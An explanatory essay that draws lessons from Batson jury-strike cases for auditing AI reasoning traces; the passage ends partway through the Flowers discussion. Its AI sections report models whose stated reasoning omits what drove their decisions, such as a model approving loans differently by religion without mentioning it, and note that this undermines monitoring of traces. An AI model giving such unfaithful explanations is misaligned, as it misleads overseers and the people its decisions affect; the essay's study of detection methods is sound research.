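# Detecting Pretextual Reasons in AI Reasoning Traces: Lessons from Jury-Strike Litigation

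## What is a pretext, and how can a reasoning trace contain one?

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the actual reason for a decision. American courts look for pretexts in several areas of law, including an employer's reasons for dismissing a worker and a government agency's reasons for a policy. In a comment on pretext in American law, Erica Hudson recounts how the Department of Commerce said it wanted a citizenship question on the 2020 census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a reason Chief Justice John Roberts found "contrived". Since 1986, trial judges have had to make the same kind of finding about jury selection. A lawyer who removes a prospective juror may have to give a reason, and the judge then has to decide whether it is the real one.

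Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that generate text, have a similar problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers often assume that this text shows how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated from 1,000 recent papers that about a quarter of those using such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. But the text can omit what influenced the answer. Judges have dealt with reasons of this kind for four decades, often with discouraging results, and some of the methods they turned to may work for models.

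### Peremptory strikes and the Batson challenge

Jury selection varies from place to place, but the U.S. Supreme Court described the usual sequence in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Officials summon a random group of citizens to the courthouse, and some of them go to a courtroom for a particular case. The judge and the lawyers question them there, and the judge may excuse people because of their answers. A lawyer can then ask the judge to remove someone "for cause", usually a conflict of interest or an inability to be impartial. Each side also has a set number of *peremptory strikes*, which it can use to remove prospective jurors without having to show cause.

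Traditionally, lawyers did not have to justify a strike. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that lawyers often strike on "sudden impressions and unaccountable prejudices" about a person's looks or gestures, and treated that freedom as the purpose of the strike. This freedom also let prosecutors produce all-white juries, because in many places they had more strikes than there were black people in the jury pool. Under *Swain*, courts presumed in any single trial that the prosecutor had acceptable reasons, even if the strikes removed every black prospective juror. To overcome the presumption, a defendant had to show that the prosecutor had systematically struck black jurors in case after case over time.

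The U.S. Supreme Court in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) rejected this as "a crippling burden of proof". The case came from a burglary trial in which the prosecutor had six strikes and used four of them on the only four black people in the pool. The trial judge had remarked that lawyers could "strike anybody they want to". After *Batson*, a defendant could rely on the strikes in his own trial alone. A *Batson challenge*, the objection that a strike was because of race, has three steps:

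1. The objecting side makes a first showing that the circumstances suggest discrimination. A run of strikes against black jurors may be enough.
2. The lawyer who made the strike gives a race-neutral reason. It need not be strong enough to remove a juror for cause, but a bare denial or an assurance of good faith will not do.
3. The judge decides whether that reason is the actual one or a pretext.

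Later decisions extended the challenge to sex, to strikes by the defence and to civil trials.

A recent case illustrates the three steps. At the Mississippi murder trial of Terry Pitchford, who is black, the prosecutor struck four of the five black potential jurors. When the judge asked for reasons, the prosecutor answered that one juror had come back to court 15 minutes late, that two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and that the fourth was, like Pitchford, young, unmarried and a father. The judge called each reason race-neutral and went straight on to the defence's strikes. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (May 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that the trial court had left out step three. The defence never had a proper chance to argue that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in the same circumstances. The dissenters described the three steps in much the same way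 as the majority, but disagreed about whether the defence lawyers had really tried to make that argument and about how far a federal court should defer to a state one.

All four of those reasons are neutral on their face, and each may well be true of the juror, but the prosecutor may still have struck the person for a different reason. Even a weighty reason is a pretext if it played no part in the strike, whereas a thin one, such as lateness after lunch, is not a pretext if it was the real reason. Race does not have to be the only motive. In *Flowers*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the judge must decide whether discriminatory intent motivated the strike "in substantial part".

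One can also show that a reason is false without learning the true one. Hudson notes that in employment cases, a worker who proves that the employer's reason was a pretext can still lose, because the worker must also prove that the actual reason was discriminatory.

### Plausible traces and faithful ones

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model calculates that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the question also contains a wrong hint that the sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. A reader of the trace sees an arithmetic error but cannot tell where it came from.

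Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. A reasoning trace is therefore faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the answer. They argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, since anyone who could check the explanation against the model's workings would not need it. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons that come with it. Because any explanation simplifies, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough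 for a given task.

"Faithful" has other uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers call an output faithful when it agrees with what the user supplied. Barez and colleagues call reasoning faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. On that definition, a model that accurately reports its own bad logic is unfaithful. The narrower sense, accurate reporting, suits the comparison with jury strikes better, because at step three a poor reason passes if it is the real one.

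In an invented case, a bank's model receives a loan application from someone who spends 38 percent of monthly income on debts. According to the trace, the applicant has a steady job, but 38 percent leaves little room for another payment, and the model refuses the loan. An auditor then resubmits the application with only the postcode changed. In the new trace, 38 percent is manageable for someone in steady work, and the model approves the loan. Either trace would satisfy a loan officer who hadn't seen the other. The debt may have influenced both decisions, but it cannot explain why they differ. Unless the model's answers vary from one run to the next, the change of postcode caused the different outcome.

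The auditor has carried out a *paired test*, which means running a model on two inputs that differ in one factor and comparing its decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report a real pair much like the invented one in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. It described the debt ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Neither trace cited religion as a factor. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference too small to detect by reading traces one at a time.

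Arcuschin and colleagues call such a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. Changing the factor must shift decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and the model must rarely cite the factor as a reason when its decision flips. Repeating the applicant's religion while summarising the file does not count as citing it. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, so *unverbalized influence* is a safer name. Whether the influence is improper depends on the task. In jury selection, *Batson* already prohibits strikes based on race.

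Their test looks for a reason that affected the model's answer but was left out of its explanation. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) uses legal questions to look for stated reasons that did not affect the answer. The study required seven models to name the statute or precedent behind a verdict, then kept the facts of the case and swapped the named authority for an unrelated one. It read each model's developing verdict from its internal states. The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. Yet on CaseHOLD, one of the four sets of legal questions, swapping the authority changed the verdict at most 21.7 percent of the time. On questions from the European Court of Human Rights and the U.S. Supreme Court, the range was 30 to 76.7 percent. A verdict that stayed the same after the swap did not depend on the named authority, though it may still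 be right, since the facts alone may be enough to support it.

None of these tests measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that these proxies can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

Some pretexts are lies. For example, a lawyer who strikes a juror because of race but tells the judge that the reason was the juror's occupation knows that the statement is false.

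Another lawyer might say the same thing and believe it. *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, a law-journal article, cites research suggesting that people are very good at finding neutral explanations for biased judgments. *Antidiscrimination Law Through a Sociolegal Lens* (Offit, 2022) draws on fieldwork among federal prosecutors, some of whom chose jurors by gut feeling or by likening them to relatives and colleagues. Someone who decides that way may not know why they made the choice. Offit concludes that neither deliberate discrimination nor unconscious stereotyping alone explains the exclusion of jurors, and criticises the *Batson* doctrine for presuming, in most jurisdictions, that the lawyer acted deliberately.

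With a language model, it is not clear that either description applies, because lying requires an intention to mislead and a sincere mistake requires a belief about one's own motives. A factor might change a model's output without being mentioned in the text at all. We can still classify what is wrong with the text. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, distinguishes fabricated justifications from omissions, such as an unmentioned assumption, and from arguments that stress supporting considerations and play down the rest. We can see that the invented loan traces omit the postcode and vary in how much they emphasize debt without needing a theory of the model's mind.

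A test of causal influence also does not depend on what the model intended. If changing the postcode changes enough decisions, the postcode influences the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise argue that the gap between trace and decision undermines monitoring whether or not the omission is deliberate. Such evidence would settle less in court, because *Batson* forbids purposeful discrimination, and a judge who knows that race made a difference still has to infer a purpose.

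### Auditing explanations and auditing outcomes

There are two broad ways to check a decision. An *explanation audit* examines the reasons someone has stated for it. A judge does this by watching a prosecutor's demeanour as they defend a strike, and a bank employee does it by reading a trace and finding it sensible. An *outcome audit* examines the pattern of decisions across cases, or the results of paired tests, whatever the stated reasons are. *Swain* in effect allowed only an outcome audit, and required so much proof that almost no defendant could succeed. *Batson* added an explanation audit and still allowed outcome evidence. In *Flowers*, the U.S. Supreme Court's list of evidence a defendant may present included strike statistics and side-by-side comparisons of black jurors the prosecutor struck with white jurors the prosecutor kept.

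The table below matches the parts of a strike dispute with the parts of a model audit. Every row is an inference that still has to be tested, because the court opinions concern lawyers and the technical papers concern software.

| Strike dispute | Model audit | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The strike | The model's decision | A lawyer has a handful of strikes per trial; a model may decide thousands of cases |
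| The lawyer's stated reason | The reasoning trace | The lawyer explains after striking; the model writes before answering |
| Jurors of another race whom the lawyer kept | Paired inputs | Two jurors differ in many ways; paired inputs should differ in one |
| The lawyer's record of strikes | The log of the model's decisions | The record may cover few jurors; the log can be very long |
| The lawyer's private notes | The model's internals, the numerical states inside it | Notes are in words; researchers have to decode internals |

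The second row is the most doubtful because it depends on whether a trace is part of how the model decides or an account it produces after deciding. The table also doesn't show that everyone in the courtroom knows which hidden reason is at issue in a *Batson* challenge, whereas the auditor of a lending model may start without a specific suspicion, and an application contains many details besides the postcode.

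## How well did judges detect false reasons by questioning them?

Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the majority in *Batson* but doubted that its procedure would work. He predicted that prosecutors would easily offer neutral reasons and that judges would struggle to second-guess them, especially when the reason was a juror's manner. He thought only a ban on peremptory strikes would end the discrimination. Studies of court rulings since then mostly support him. They count how often courts accepted lawyers' reasons and how often appeal courts overturned the result. None measures how often trial judges believed a false reason, because that would require knowing each lawyer's real motive.

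### What courts accepted

Raphael and Ungvarsky (1993), in *Excuses, Excuses*, looked up every published lower-court decision up to January 1992 that cited *Batson*, more than 2,000 in all, and kept the 824 that applied its procedure. Of these, 695 came from state courts and 129 from federal courts, and most were appeals. The courts had accepted the "vast majority" of the reasons. When they rejected a prosecutor's answer, the prosecutor had often admitted that race played a part or had given no reason at all, and some courts accepted even those answers.

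Most of the reasons fell into twelve categories, which together covered almost anyone. Raphael and Ungvarsky imagine a prosecutor who strikes a juror called Pat for being black. The prosecutor can object that Pat has sat on a jury before or never has, is too young or too old, has the wrong job or no job, or has a bothersome demeanour. Real cases were similar. In a Missouri case from 1990, a prosecutor struck two black jurors because they were the defendant's age and two more because they were old, but kept a white juror who was over sixty. The appeal court upheld the strikes. Other courts let prosecutors remove a cook whose job was not "worldly" enough, a librarian who did not meet enough people at work and a scientist who might want the evidence presented scientifically. Courts accepted unemployment as a reason in every case but one.

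Any of these reasons could be genuine. A prosecutor may really distrust librarians, for example. But if a court will accept both youth and old age as reasons for a strike, a prosecutor's statement that a juror was too young gives the judge almost no information about whether race mattered.

*Batson in Practice* (Melilli, 1996) treated early rulings as evidence of "the thought processes of lawyers", which had been secret when lawyers did not have to explain their strikes. Lawyers told judges they had removed people for being from Texas, being from New York or having too much education. Melilli called many of the reasons "silly, if not offensive".

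Two later studies counted how often appeal courts found that a trial judge had made an error. In *Thirty Years of Disappointment*, Pollitt and Warren (2016) reviewed the published decisions of North Carolina's two appeal courts from 1986 to September 2016. For Berkeley Law's *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a law professor and five students read 683 decisions of California's intermediate appeal courts. Neither team was neutral. Pollitt had spent more than 25 years representing defendants in North Carolina appeals, and the Berkeley team worked in a clinic that defends people facing the death penalty. But their counts come from public rulings, so anyone can check them.

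| Appeal court | Period | Cases decided | Cases in which it found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Supreme Court | 1986–2016 | 74 | 0 |
| North Carolina Court of Appeals, strikes against minority jurors | 1986–2016 | 40 | 1 |
| California Supreme Court | 30 years to 2020 | 142 | 3 |
| California Courts of Appeal | 2006–2018 | 683 | 18 |

The one successful objection in North Carolina, in *State v. Wright* (2008), hardly counts as the detection of a false reason. The defendant objected to strikes against seven black jurors, and the prosecutor explained only five of them. The court ruled that a strike without a reason could not stand. Pollitt and Warren found that in the rest of the 114 cases, the courts never ruled that a prosecutor who gave a reason had discriminated.

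In the California study, prosecutors cited the juror's demeanour, such as a poor attitude or a lack of eye contact, in 40.6 percent of cases. They cited a close relationship with someone the police had stopped or a court had convicted in about 35 percent, and distrust of the police or the courts in about 34 percent. Many of these reasons may have been true and sincere. As Berkeley Law points out, black and white Americans have had different experiences with the police, so a prosecutor who sincerely strikes everyone who distrusts the police will still remove more black jurors, and a search for false reasons will not detect this.

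### Why questioning a reason revealed so little

In 1995, the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier to supply a reason. The prosecutor in *Purkett v. Elem* said he had struck a man because of his long, unkempt hair, his moustache and his beard. The Court accepted this at step two of the *Batson* procedure, saying that a reason at that step does not have to be "persuasive, or even plausible". Judges were to consider plausibility at step three, where the Court said they "may (and probably will)" find fantastic reasons to be pretexts. Some state courts had already been as lenient. Raphael and Ungvarsky quote a 1988 Mississippi ruling that *Batson* does not rule out a reason that fair-minded people might think absurd.

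*Purkett* has some logic, since a judge who rejected every silly reason would penalise lawyers who follow hunches and are honest about it. But *Batson* had required a reason related to the particular case, so a judge could previously have rejected a beard as irrelevant without going further. After *Purkett*, the judge also had to decide whether the prosecutor was sincere. Some courts merged the two steps. Pollitt and Warren cite a 1996 decision in which North Carolina's highest court said it would approve "implausible or even fantastic" reasons.

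Judges do not like to call a lawyer insincere, particularly when the finding also means that the lawyer discriminated by race. *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, quotes a federal appeals court that wrote in 2010 that no judge wants to suggest that "a fellow professional", perhaps one the judge has known for years, is striking jurors because of race. This is judges' own account of their discomfort, and it does not show how many rulings that discomfort changed. But it fits the pattern in the early cases, where courts were most willing to reject a reason when the prosecutor had already confessed or said nothing, since neither situation required them to call anyone a liar.

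An appeal court may not correct a trial judge who is too trusting, because it treats the judge's decision about a lawyer's motive as a finding of fact and overturns it only if it is clearly wrong. This is sensible because the trial judge was in the room and a transcript does not record gestures such as a shrug. But in North Carolina, prosecutors said they had struck minority jurors for folding their arms, leaning away, being hostile or smiling, and the appeal courts usually had only the prosecutor's word that any of it had happened. In *State v. Tirado* (2004), a prosecutor who had struck a woman had trouble saying what was wrong with her and told the judge, "I don't know." The state's highest court upheld the strike because the trial judge was in the best position to assess the prosecutor's credibility.

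The U.S. Supreme Court limited this kind of deference in *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008). If a trial judge rejects an objection without explanation, an appeal court may not assume that the judge saw the nervousness or inattention the prosecutor described. Pollitt and Warren complain that North Carolina's courts kept deferring even when the trial judge had made no finding about demeanour. In such a case, the trial judge accepts the lawyer's account, the appeal court accepts the judge's ruling, and neither checks the account against anything else.

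Prosecutors also had help in choosing their reasons. In 2012 Gregory Weeks, a North Carolina trial judge, found that prosecutors in the state had passed around a "cheat sheet" in the 1990s that listed acceptable reasons for striking minority jurors, including "air of defiance", "arms folded" and "lack of eye contact". The state's highest court vacated Weeks's orders in 2015 because of a procedural error, without ruling on whether his findings were right. The list makes a familiar reason weaker evidence, because a prosecutor who has the list can give that reason whether or not it is true. But Pollitt and Warren go too far in saying that the list's resemblance to the reasons prosecutors gave in court shows those reasons were "pure pretext". Whoever writes such a list will naturally include common reasons, and some prosecutors who cited folded arms may have cared about them.

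California's training manuals show the same problem more clearly. California Attorneys for Criminal Justice (2020), an association of defence lawyers, cited several of them in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court, including one from San Francisco called *Mr. Wheeler Goes to Washington*. (*People v. Wheeler*, decided in 1978, was California's forerunner of *Batson*.) According to Berkeley Law, manuals of this kind advised prosecutors to trust their gut reactions to a juror's face, clothing or hairstyle, and gave them long lists of reasons that courts had already approved. A prosecutor who follows both pieces of advice strikes a juror on instinct and then explains the strike with a reason from the list. That reason can be sincere, accurate about the juror and acceptable to the judge, yet have little to do with the decision. A language model that has learned which explanations people approve of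 might do something similar, but this is an inference from lawyers to software and needs its own evidence.

Lawyers also have a motive to believe their own explanations. *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* describes them as caught between their duty to win for the client and a rule against acting on what they think they know about race and juries. One trial lawyer it quotes admitted that "pretext is the name of the game". Others may never notice that race affected them. Marshall warned in 1986 that a prosecutor's unconscious racism could make a black juror seem "sullen" or "distant" when a white juror behaving identically would not, and that the judge's own unconscious racism could make that description seem right. Bennett (2013), a federal trial judge, named *Batson* challenges as one of two parts of jury selection that handle implicit bias badly. Cross-examination can expose a lawyer who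 is hiding the true reason, but it is much less useful against one who does not know it.

### An experiment with the juror's race

A court cannot rerun a strike with a juror of a different race. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, approximated this in an experiment with college students, advanced law students and practising lawyers. Each participant played a prosecutor with one strike left in a trial for robbery and aggravated assault, and had to remove one of two prospective jurors. Sommers and Norton had written the two profiles to be equally unattractive to a prosecutor. The first juror was familiar with police misconduct, while the second was sceptical about statistics, a drawback because the case relied heavily on DNA evidence.

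Some participants read that the first juror was black and the second white. For the others, Sommers and Norton switched the races and changed nothing else. The percentages below come from *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*.

| | Struck when black | Struck when white |
|---|---|---|
| Juror familiar with police misconduct | 77% | 53% |
| Juror sceptical about statistics | 47% | 23% |

Being black made each juror 24 percentage points more likely to be struck. Yet participants rarely mentioned race when they explained their choices. As their most important reason, 96 percent cited either the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's doubts about statistics.

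Out of 100 participants who read that the first juror was black, about 77 would strike him. About 53 would have struck him if he had been white, so roughly 24 of the 77 strikes depended on his race, assuming that the groups were alike and that being black never protected a juror. All 77 participants can cite his familiarity with police misconduct, which is in his file and would worry many prosecutors. That reason may fully explain 53 of the strikes, but it is not enough to explain the other 24. A judge who hears the 77 explanations one after another has no way to tell which strikes depended on race. For the second juror, the share that depended on race is even larger, at about half of the strikes against him when he was black.

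The experiment does not show whether the participants concealed the influence of race or failed to notice it. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit this influence even when they know nothing about *Batson*'s restrictions, which suggests that the law is not the only reason they don't mention it. The participants also did not face a judge. Close questioning might have caught a few of them, but it is hard to see which question would do so when the stated reason is true of the juror and relevant to the case.

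*The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, an undergraduate thesis with a similar design and 336 participants, found a weaker effect. Participants playing a prosecutor were only slightly more likely to exclude a black juror than a white one, and again gave race-neutral reasons. When the researchers warned participants about the use of race, the difference disappeared. The size of the effect evidently depends on the set-up, but participants' explanations did not reveal the effect of race in either experiment.

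### Pitchford v. Cain

In the *Pitchford* case from Mississippi, the trial judge never decided whether to believe the prosecutor. In 2004, Terry Pitchford, then 18, and a 16-year-old robbed a grocery store, and the owner was shot dead. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row* (2026), 40 black residents reported for jury service. The court excused five on statutory grounds and 30 for cause, mainly because of their views on the death penalty. The prosecutor then struck four of the remaining five. The county was about 40 percent black, but a jury of 11 white people and one black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death.

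When the defence renewed its objection at the end of jury selection, the judge replied that its objections were "clear in the record", repeated that all the reasons were race-neutral, and on that basis found no *Batson* violation. The judge skipped the step of deciding whether the reasons were genuine, even though almost any pretext is race-neutral on its face.

On 28 May 2026, twenty years after the trial, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Mississippi Supreme Court had been unreasonable to hold that Pitchford had waived the argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that "things broke down", perhaps through confusion, oversight or haste. The majority did not find any of the four reasons false, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. The Equal Justice Initiative reported this as a new trial, but the opinion does not order one. Denning (2026) notes in *Case Summary*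 that the prosecutor and trial judge were the same as in *Flowers v. Mississippi*, where the Court had found discrimination seven years earlier.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which three other justices joined, is strong on waiver. During jury selection, Pitchford's lawyers had argued only from numbers: the prosecutor had left one of five black jurors, in a pool that was already whiter than the county. When they raised the objection again, they asked to "reserve" it and repeated the numbers. The claim that the prosecutor had kept similar white jurors first appeared in one sentence of a post-trial motion. One of the trial lawyers later said she had failed to challenge the prosecutor's reasons as pretexts. Gorsuch also doubted that the judge had silenced the defence, since on the next page of the transcript its lawyers interrupted another lawyer and then the judge.

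The dissent also describes the reasons more fully than the majority does. The juror who came back late from lunch also had a history of mental problems, and the young father had said he had no opinion on the death penalty. Gorsuch's main argument was that a federal court may set aside a state court's reading of the record only if the record compels a different one, not just because the federal court prefers another. He argued that this record did not compel a different reading.

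If Gorsuch is right, the defence lawyers were at fault rather than the judge, but the reasons still went untested. *Batson* relies on an opponent to challenge the stated reason. If the opponent challenges it too late or not at all, the judge can accept four reasons in a row without examining any of them.

### Do few reversals mean that judges failed?

An appeal court that finds a violation in 18 of 683 cases may have ruled correctly in the other 665. Appeals can also leave out cases in which the trial judge detected a false reason. Defendants appeal after a conviction, usually because the trial judge rejected their objection. If the judge disbelieved the prosecutor and seated the juror, there may be nothing to appeal and no published ruling to count. In *State v. Fletcher* (1998), a North Carolina case, the trial judge found one of the prosecutor's strikes discriminatory, and we know this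 only because the defendant appealed over a different juror. Elisabeth Semel, who led the Berkeley study, told Law360 that its statistics are somewhat skewed because reliable data came only from appeals.

It also reports that, in cases where the defence objected to a prosecutor's strikes, the objection concerned black jurors 71.6 percent of the time. For the same reason, this figure is not the share of all trials in which prosecutors struck a black juror.

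Perhaps judges rarely find pretexts because *Batson* scared lawyers out of discriminating. Offit found some evidence of this among federal prosecutors, who worried that a challenge would publicly mark them as discriminators. Some would not strike any black jurors, or gave up peremptory strikes altogether. Others rechecked their reasons for anything that could be called biased, and others concentrated on striking white men. The effect of the warning in the undergraduate thesis also supports the idea that people can restrain themselves, at least in an experiment. But the same fear that prevents some discriminatory strikes also leads lawyers to prepare better excuses for others.

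If deterrence were the main explanation, though, prosecutors should have struck black and other jurors at similar rates. Pollitt and Warren report a Michigan State University study of 173 capital trials in North Carolina between 1990 and 2010, in which prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of eligible black jurors and 25.7 percent of all others. After the researchers adjusted for race-neutral characteristics, the strike rate for black jurors was still about two and a half times the rate for others. *Batson* may have kept the gap from being wider, but it did not close the gap in those trials.

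Many objections may also have been weak, since a defence lawyer loses little by objecting. If lawyers object often, most objections will deserve to fail, but the strongest should still succeed. In *State v. Thomas* (1991), a North Carolina prosecutor struck seven of eight eligible black jurors, partly for being young or evasive, and the defendant argued that white jurors with the same characteristics had stayed. In *State v. Bell* (2004), the prosecutor struck nine of eleven minority jurors. Both defendants lost. These numbers do not prove that a particular reason was false, but they make it hard to believe that weak objections alone explain why no violation was found in 74 cases. In every other state in the same federal circuit, the highest court or another appeal court had found at least one violation.

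California offers an even better comparison because two sets of judges reviewed cases from the same trial courts. Between 1993 and 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted relief in 15 percent of the California *Batson* cases it reviewed. That was almost six times the rate of the state's intermediate courts, even though federal law required the Ninth Circuit to be more deferential. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, since prisoners who persist as far as a federal court may have better claims than those who give up. Unless selection explains the whole difference, the state courts upheld some strikes that federal judges found indefensible.

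North Carolina's appeal courts found discrimination despite a stated reason in only two cases, both involving black defendants who had struck white jurors. Pollitt and Warren find this disturbing, and note that in one of the two the court rejected the same type of reason it had routinely accepted from prosecutors. But in both cases the trial judge had already disbelieved the defence lawyer, and the appeal court upheld that finding. Deference to trial judges would have produced the same pattern. If there was a double standard, these two cases suggest it began with the trial judges.

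The appeal records therefore support a fairly firm conclusion that appeal courts in two states let many doubtful reasons stand, but they support only a much less certain conclusion about trial judges. A random sample of trials, including those that nobody appealed, would show how often judges upheld an objection, but not how often they were right. To test that, researchers could repeat Sommers and Norton's experiment and have judges question the participants about their strikes. They could then check whether the judges disbelieved people more often in the version where race had raised the number of strikes.

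*Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations* concedes that *Batson* does poorly at trial and that appeals are extremely hard to win, but argues that it is still the strongest claim of discrimination a convicted defendant has. Evidence that was unavailable during jury selection, such as the prosecutor's notes or an office's training materials, can emerge after the trial, and a successful appeal brings automatic reversal. Winning can take a very long time. Clarke (2025), in *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection*, reports that a federal court ruled in June 2025 that an Alabama prosecutor had purposefully discriminated in a case with a death sentence from 1990.

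In the early cases, courts that rejected a reason had usually checked it against other evidence. A Missouri prosecutor claimed to have struck a liquor store owner because he probably knew police officers, but the appeal court noted that the prosecutor had never asked him whether he did. An Illinois prosecutor struck a 34-year-old black man as too young to appreciate the gravity of a rape, but the state's supreme court noted that the prosecutor had not struck an 18-year-old white man. The majority in *Pitchford* remarked that comparing struck jurors with those who stayed is often the only way to prove a violation at step three.

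## How does comparing similar jurors expose a false reason?

Comparative juror analysis means checking whether the reason a lawyer gave for striking one juror applied equally to jurors of another race whom the lawyer kept. Some courts did this soon after *Batson*, as in the Illinois case where a prosecutor struck a 34-year-old for being too young. The U.S. Supreme Court established the method's current importance in three death-penalty cases, *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008) and *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019).

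A stated reason implies a rule. A prosecutor who says he struck a man because jury service would disrupt his work implies that such disruption makes someone a worse juror. If he kept other people with bigger disruptions, either something else set them apart or the disruption did not cause the strike. A judge can check this without deciding whether the prosecutor looks honest. In *Flowers*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier holding that it is evidence of discrimination if the reason for striking a black juror "applies just as well" to a similar juror who is not black and whom the prosecutor kept.

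The opinions do not set out a numbered procedure, but the justices' reasoning usually follows these steps:

1. List every reason the lawyer gave for the strike.
2. For each reason, look for jurors of another race to whom it also applied and whom the lawyer kept.
3. Check whether the lawyer questioned the struck and kept jurors equally closely about it.
4. Ask what difference between them could justify the contrast, and whether the lawyer mentioned that difference when defending the strike.

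### Miller-El v. Dretke

A Dallas County jury convicted Thomas Miller-El, a black man, of murder in 1986. Prosecutors had used peremptory strikes against ten of the eleven black people still eligible to serve, including Billy Jean Fields. The prosecutor said Fields would vote for death only if he thought the defendant could not be rehabilitated, and that Fields believed anyone could be. Sandra Hearn, a white woman, had also talked about rehabilitation.

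| | Billy Jean Fields (black) | Sandra Hearn (white) |
|---|---|---|
| On rehabilitation | Thought that anyone could be rehabilitated | Supported the death penalty for criminals who could not be rehabilitated |
| On voting for death | Said he could do so even if rehabilitation was possible | Doubted that she could predict future violence, which Texas jurors had to do before a death sentence |
| Prosecutor's response | Questioned him further about rehabilitation | Asked nothing more about it |
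| Result | Struck | Accepted |

The prosecutor had misdescribed Fields's answers, and the views he attributed to Fields were closer to Hearn's. When the defence pointed out the mistake, the prosecutor added that Fields's brother had a criminal conviction. But Fields had said that he and his brother were not close, and the prosecutor had not asked how the conviction might affect him. The majority took this as a sign that the conviction was an afterthought. It reasoned that a lawyer who fails to ask properly about a supposed concern may be offering "a sham and a pretext", and the Court quoted this passage again in *Flowers*.

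The Court voted six to three for a new trial, which prosecutors said they would seek, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *U.S. Supreme Court* page on the case. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the white jurors were more attractive to a prosecutor in other ways and that none of them shared all of Fields's drawbacks. Justice David Souter replied for the majority that the prosecutor had never mentioned several of the differences Thomas relied on. A prosecutor has to "stand or fall" on the reasons he gives, and a judge who later thinks of a better reason has not shown that it caused the strike. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, doubted that any such inquiry would be enough. According to The New York Times, he wrote separately to call for an end to peremptory strikes because the use of stereotypes in jury selection seemed "better organized and more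 systematized than ever before".

### Snyder v. Louisiana

The comparison in *Snyder* (opinion on FindLaw) is easier to follow because the jurors had explained their problems to the trial judge in detail. Jury selection began on a Tuesday in August 1996, and 36 prospective jurors remained after challenges for cause. The prosecutor struck all five who were black. One of them, Jeffrey Brooks, was in his last semester at university and worried about missing compulsory student teaching. A law clerk telephoned his dean, who saw no problem if the trial ended that week. Brooks raised no further concern, and the prosecutor did not question him about it.

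The prosecutor struck Brooks the next day. He said Brooks had looked very nervous and might also vote for a lesser verdict than first-degree murder, because that would avoid a separate death-penalty hearing and let him go home sooner.

Roland Laws, who was white, had a stronger reason to hurry. He was a self-employed contractor with two houses almost finished, one with occupants due to move in that weekend. His wife had just had a hysterectomy, he was taking the children to and from school, and the couple had no relatives nearby. The prosecutor asked Laws whether he would try to make other arrangements if he had to serve, and then did not strike him. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a prosecutor who sincerely feared a hasty verdict from Brooks should have been at least as worried about Laws.

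Alito also found the fear implausible in itself, so the comparison with Laws confirmed a suspicion that the majority already had. The prosecutor had predicted a short trial, and it ended that Friday, so Brooks would have missed only two more days of teaching. Even if Brooks had been in a hurry, favouring a lesser verdict would have shortened the trial only if most of the other jurors favoured it too. If they leaned towards first-degree murder, agreeing with them would have been quickest.

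### Flowers and unequal questioning

Between 1997 and 2010, the same Mississippi prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers, who is black, six times for the murder of four people at Tardy Furniture, a shop in Winona. Winona has about 5,000 people, and many prospective jurors knew someone involved. At the sixth trial, the prosecutor struck five of six black jurors. The U.S. Supreme Court based its ruling on one of them, Carolyn Wright. She strongly favoured the death penalty and had a relative who was a prison guard, both of which would appeal to many prosecutors. The prosecutor said he struck her because she knew several defence witnesses, had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father, and had been sued by Tardy Furniture over a debt.

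Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared her with three white jurors whom the prosecutor had accepted. The defence later struck all three, but the prosecutor's willingness to keep them was still evidence of what he cared about. The counts of all acquaintances below come from Kavanaugh's opinion. The counts of defence witnesses come from the dissent by Thomas, who took them from Flowers's own briefs.

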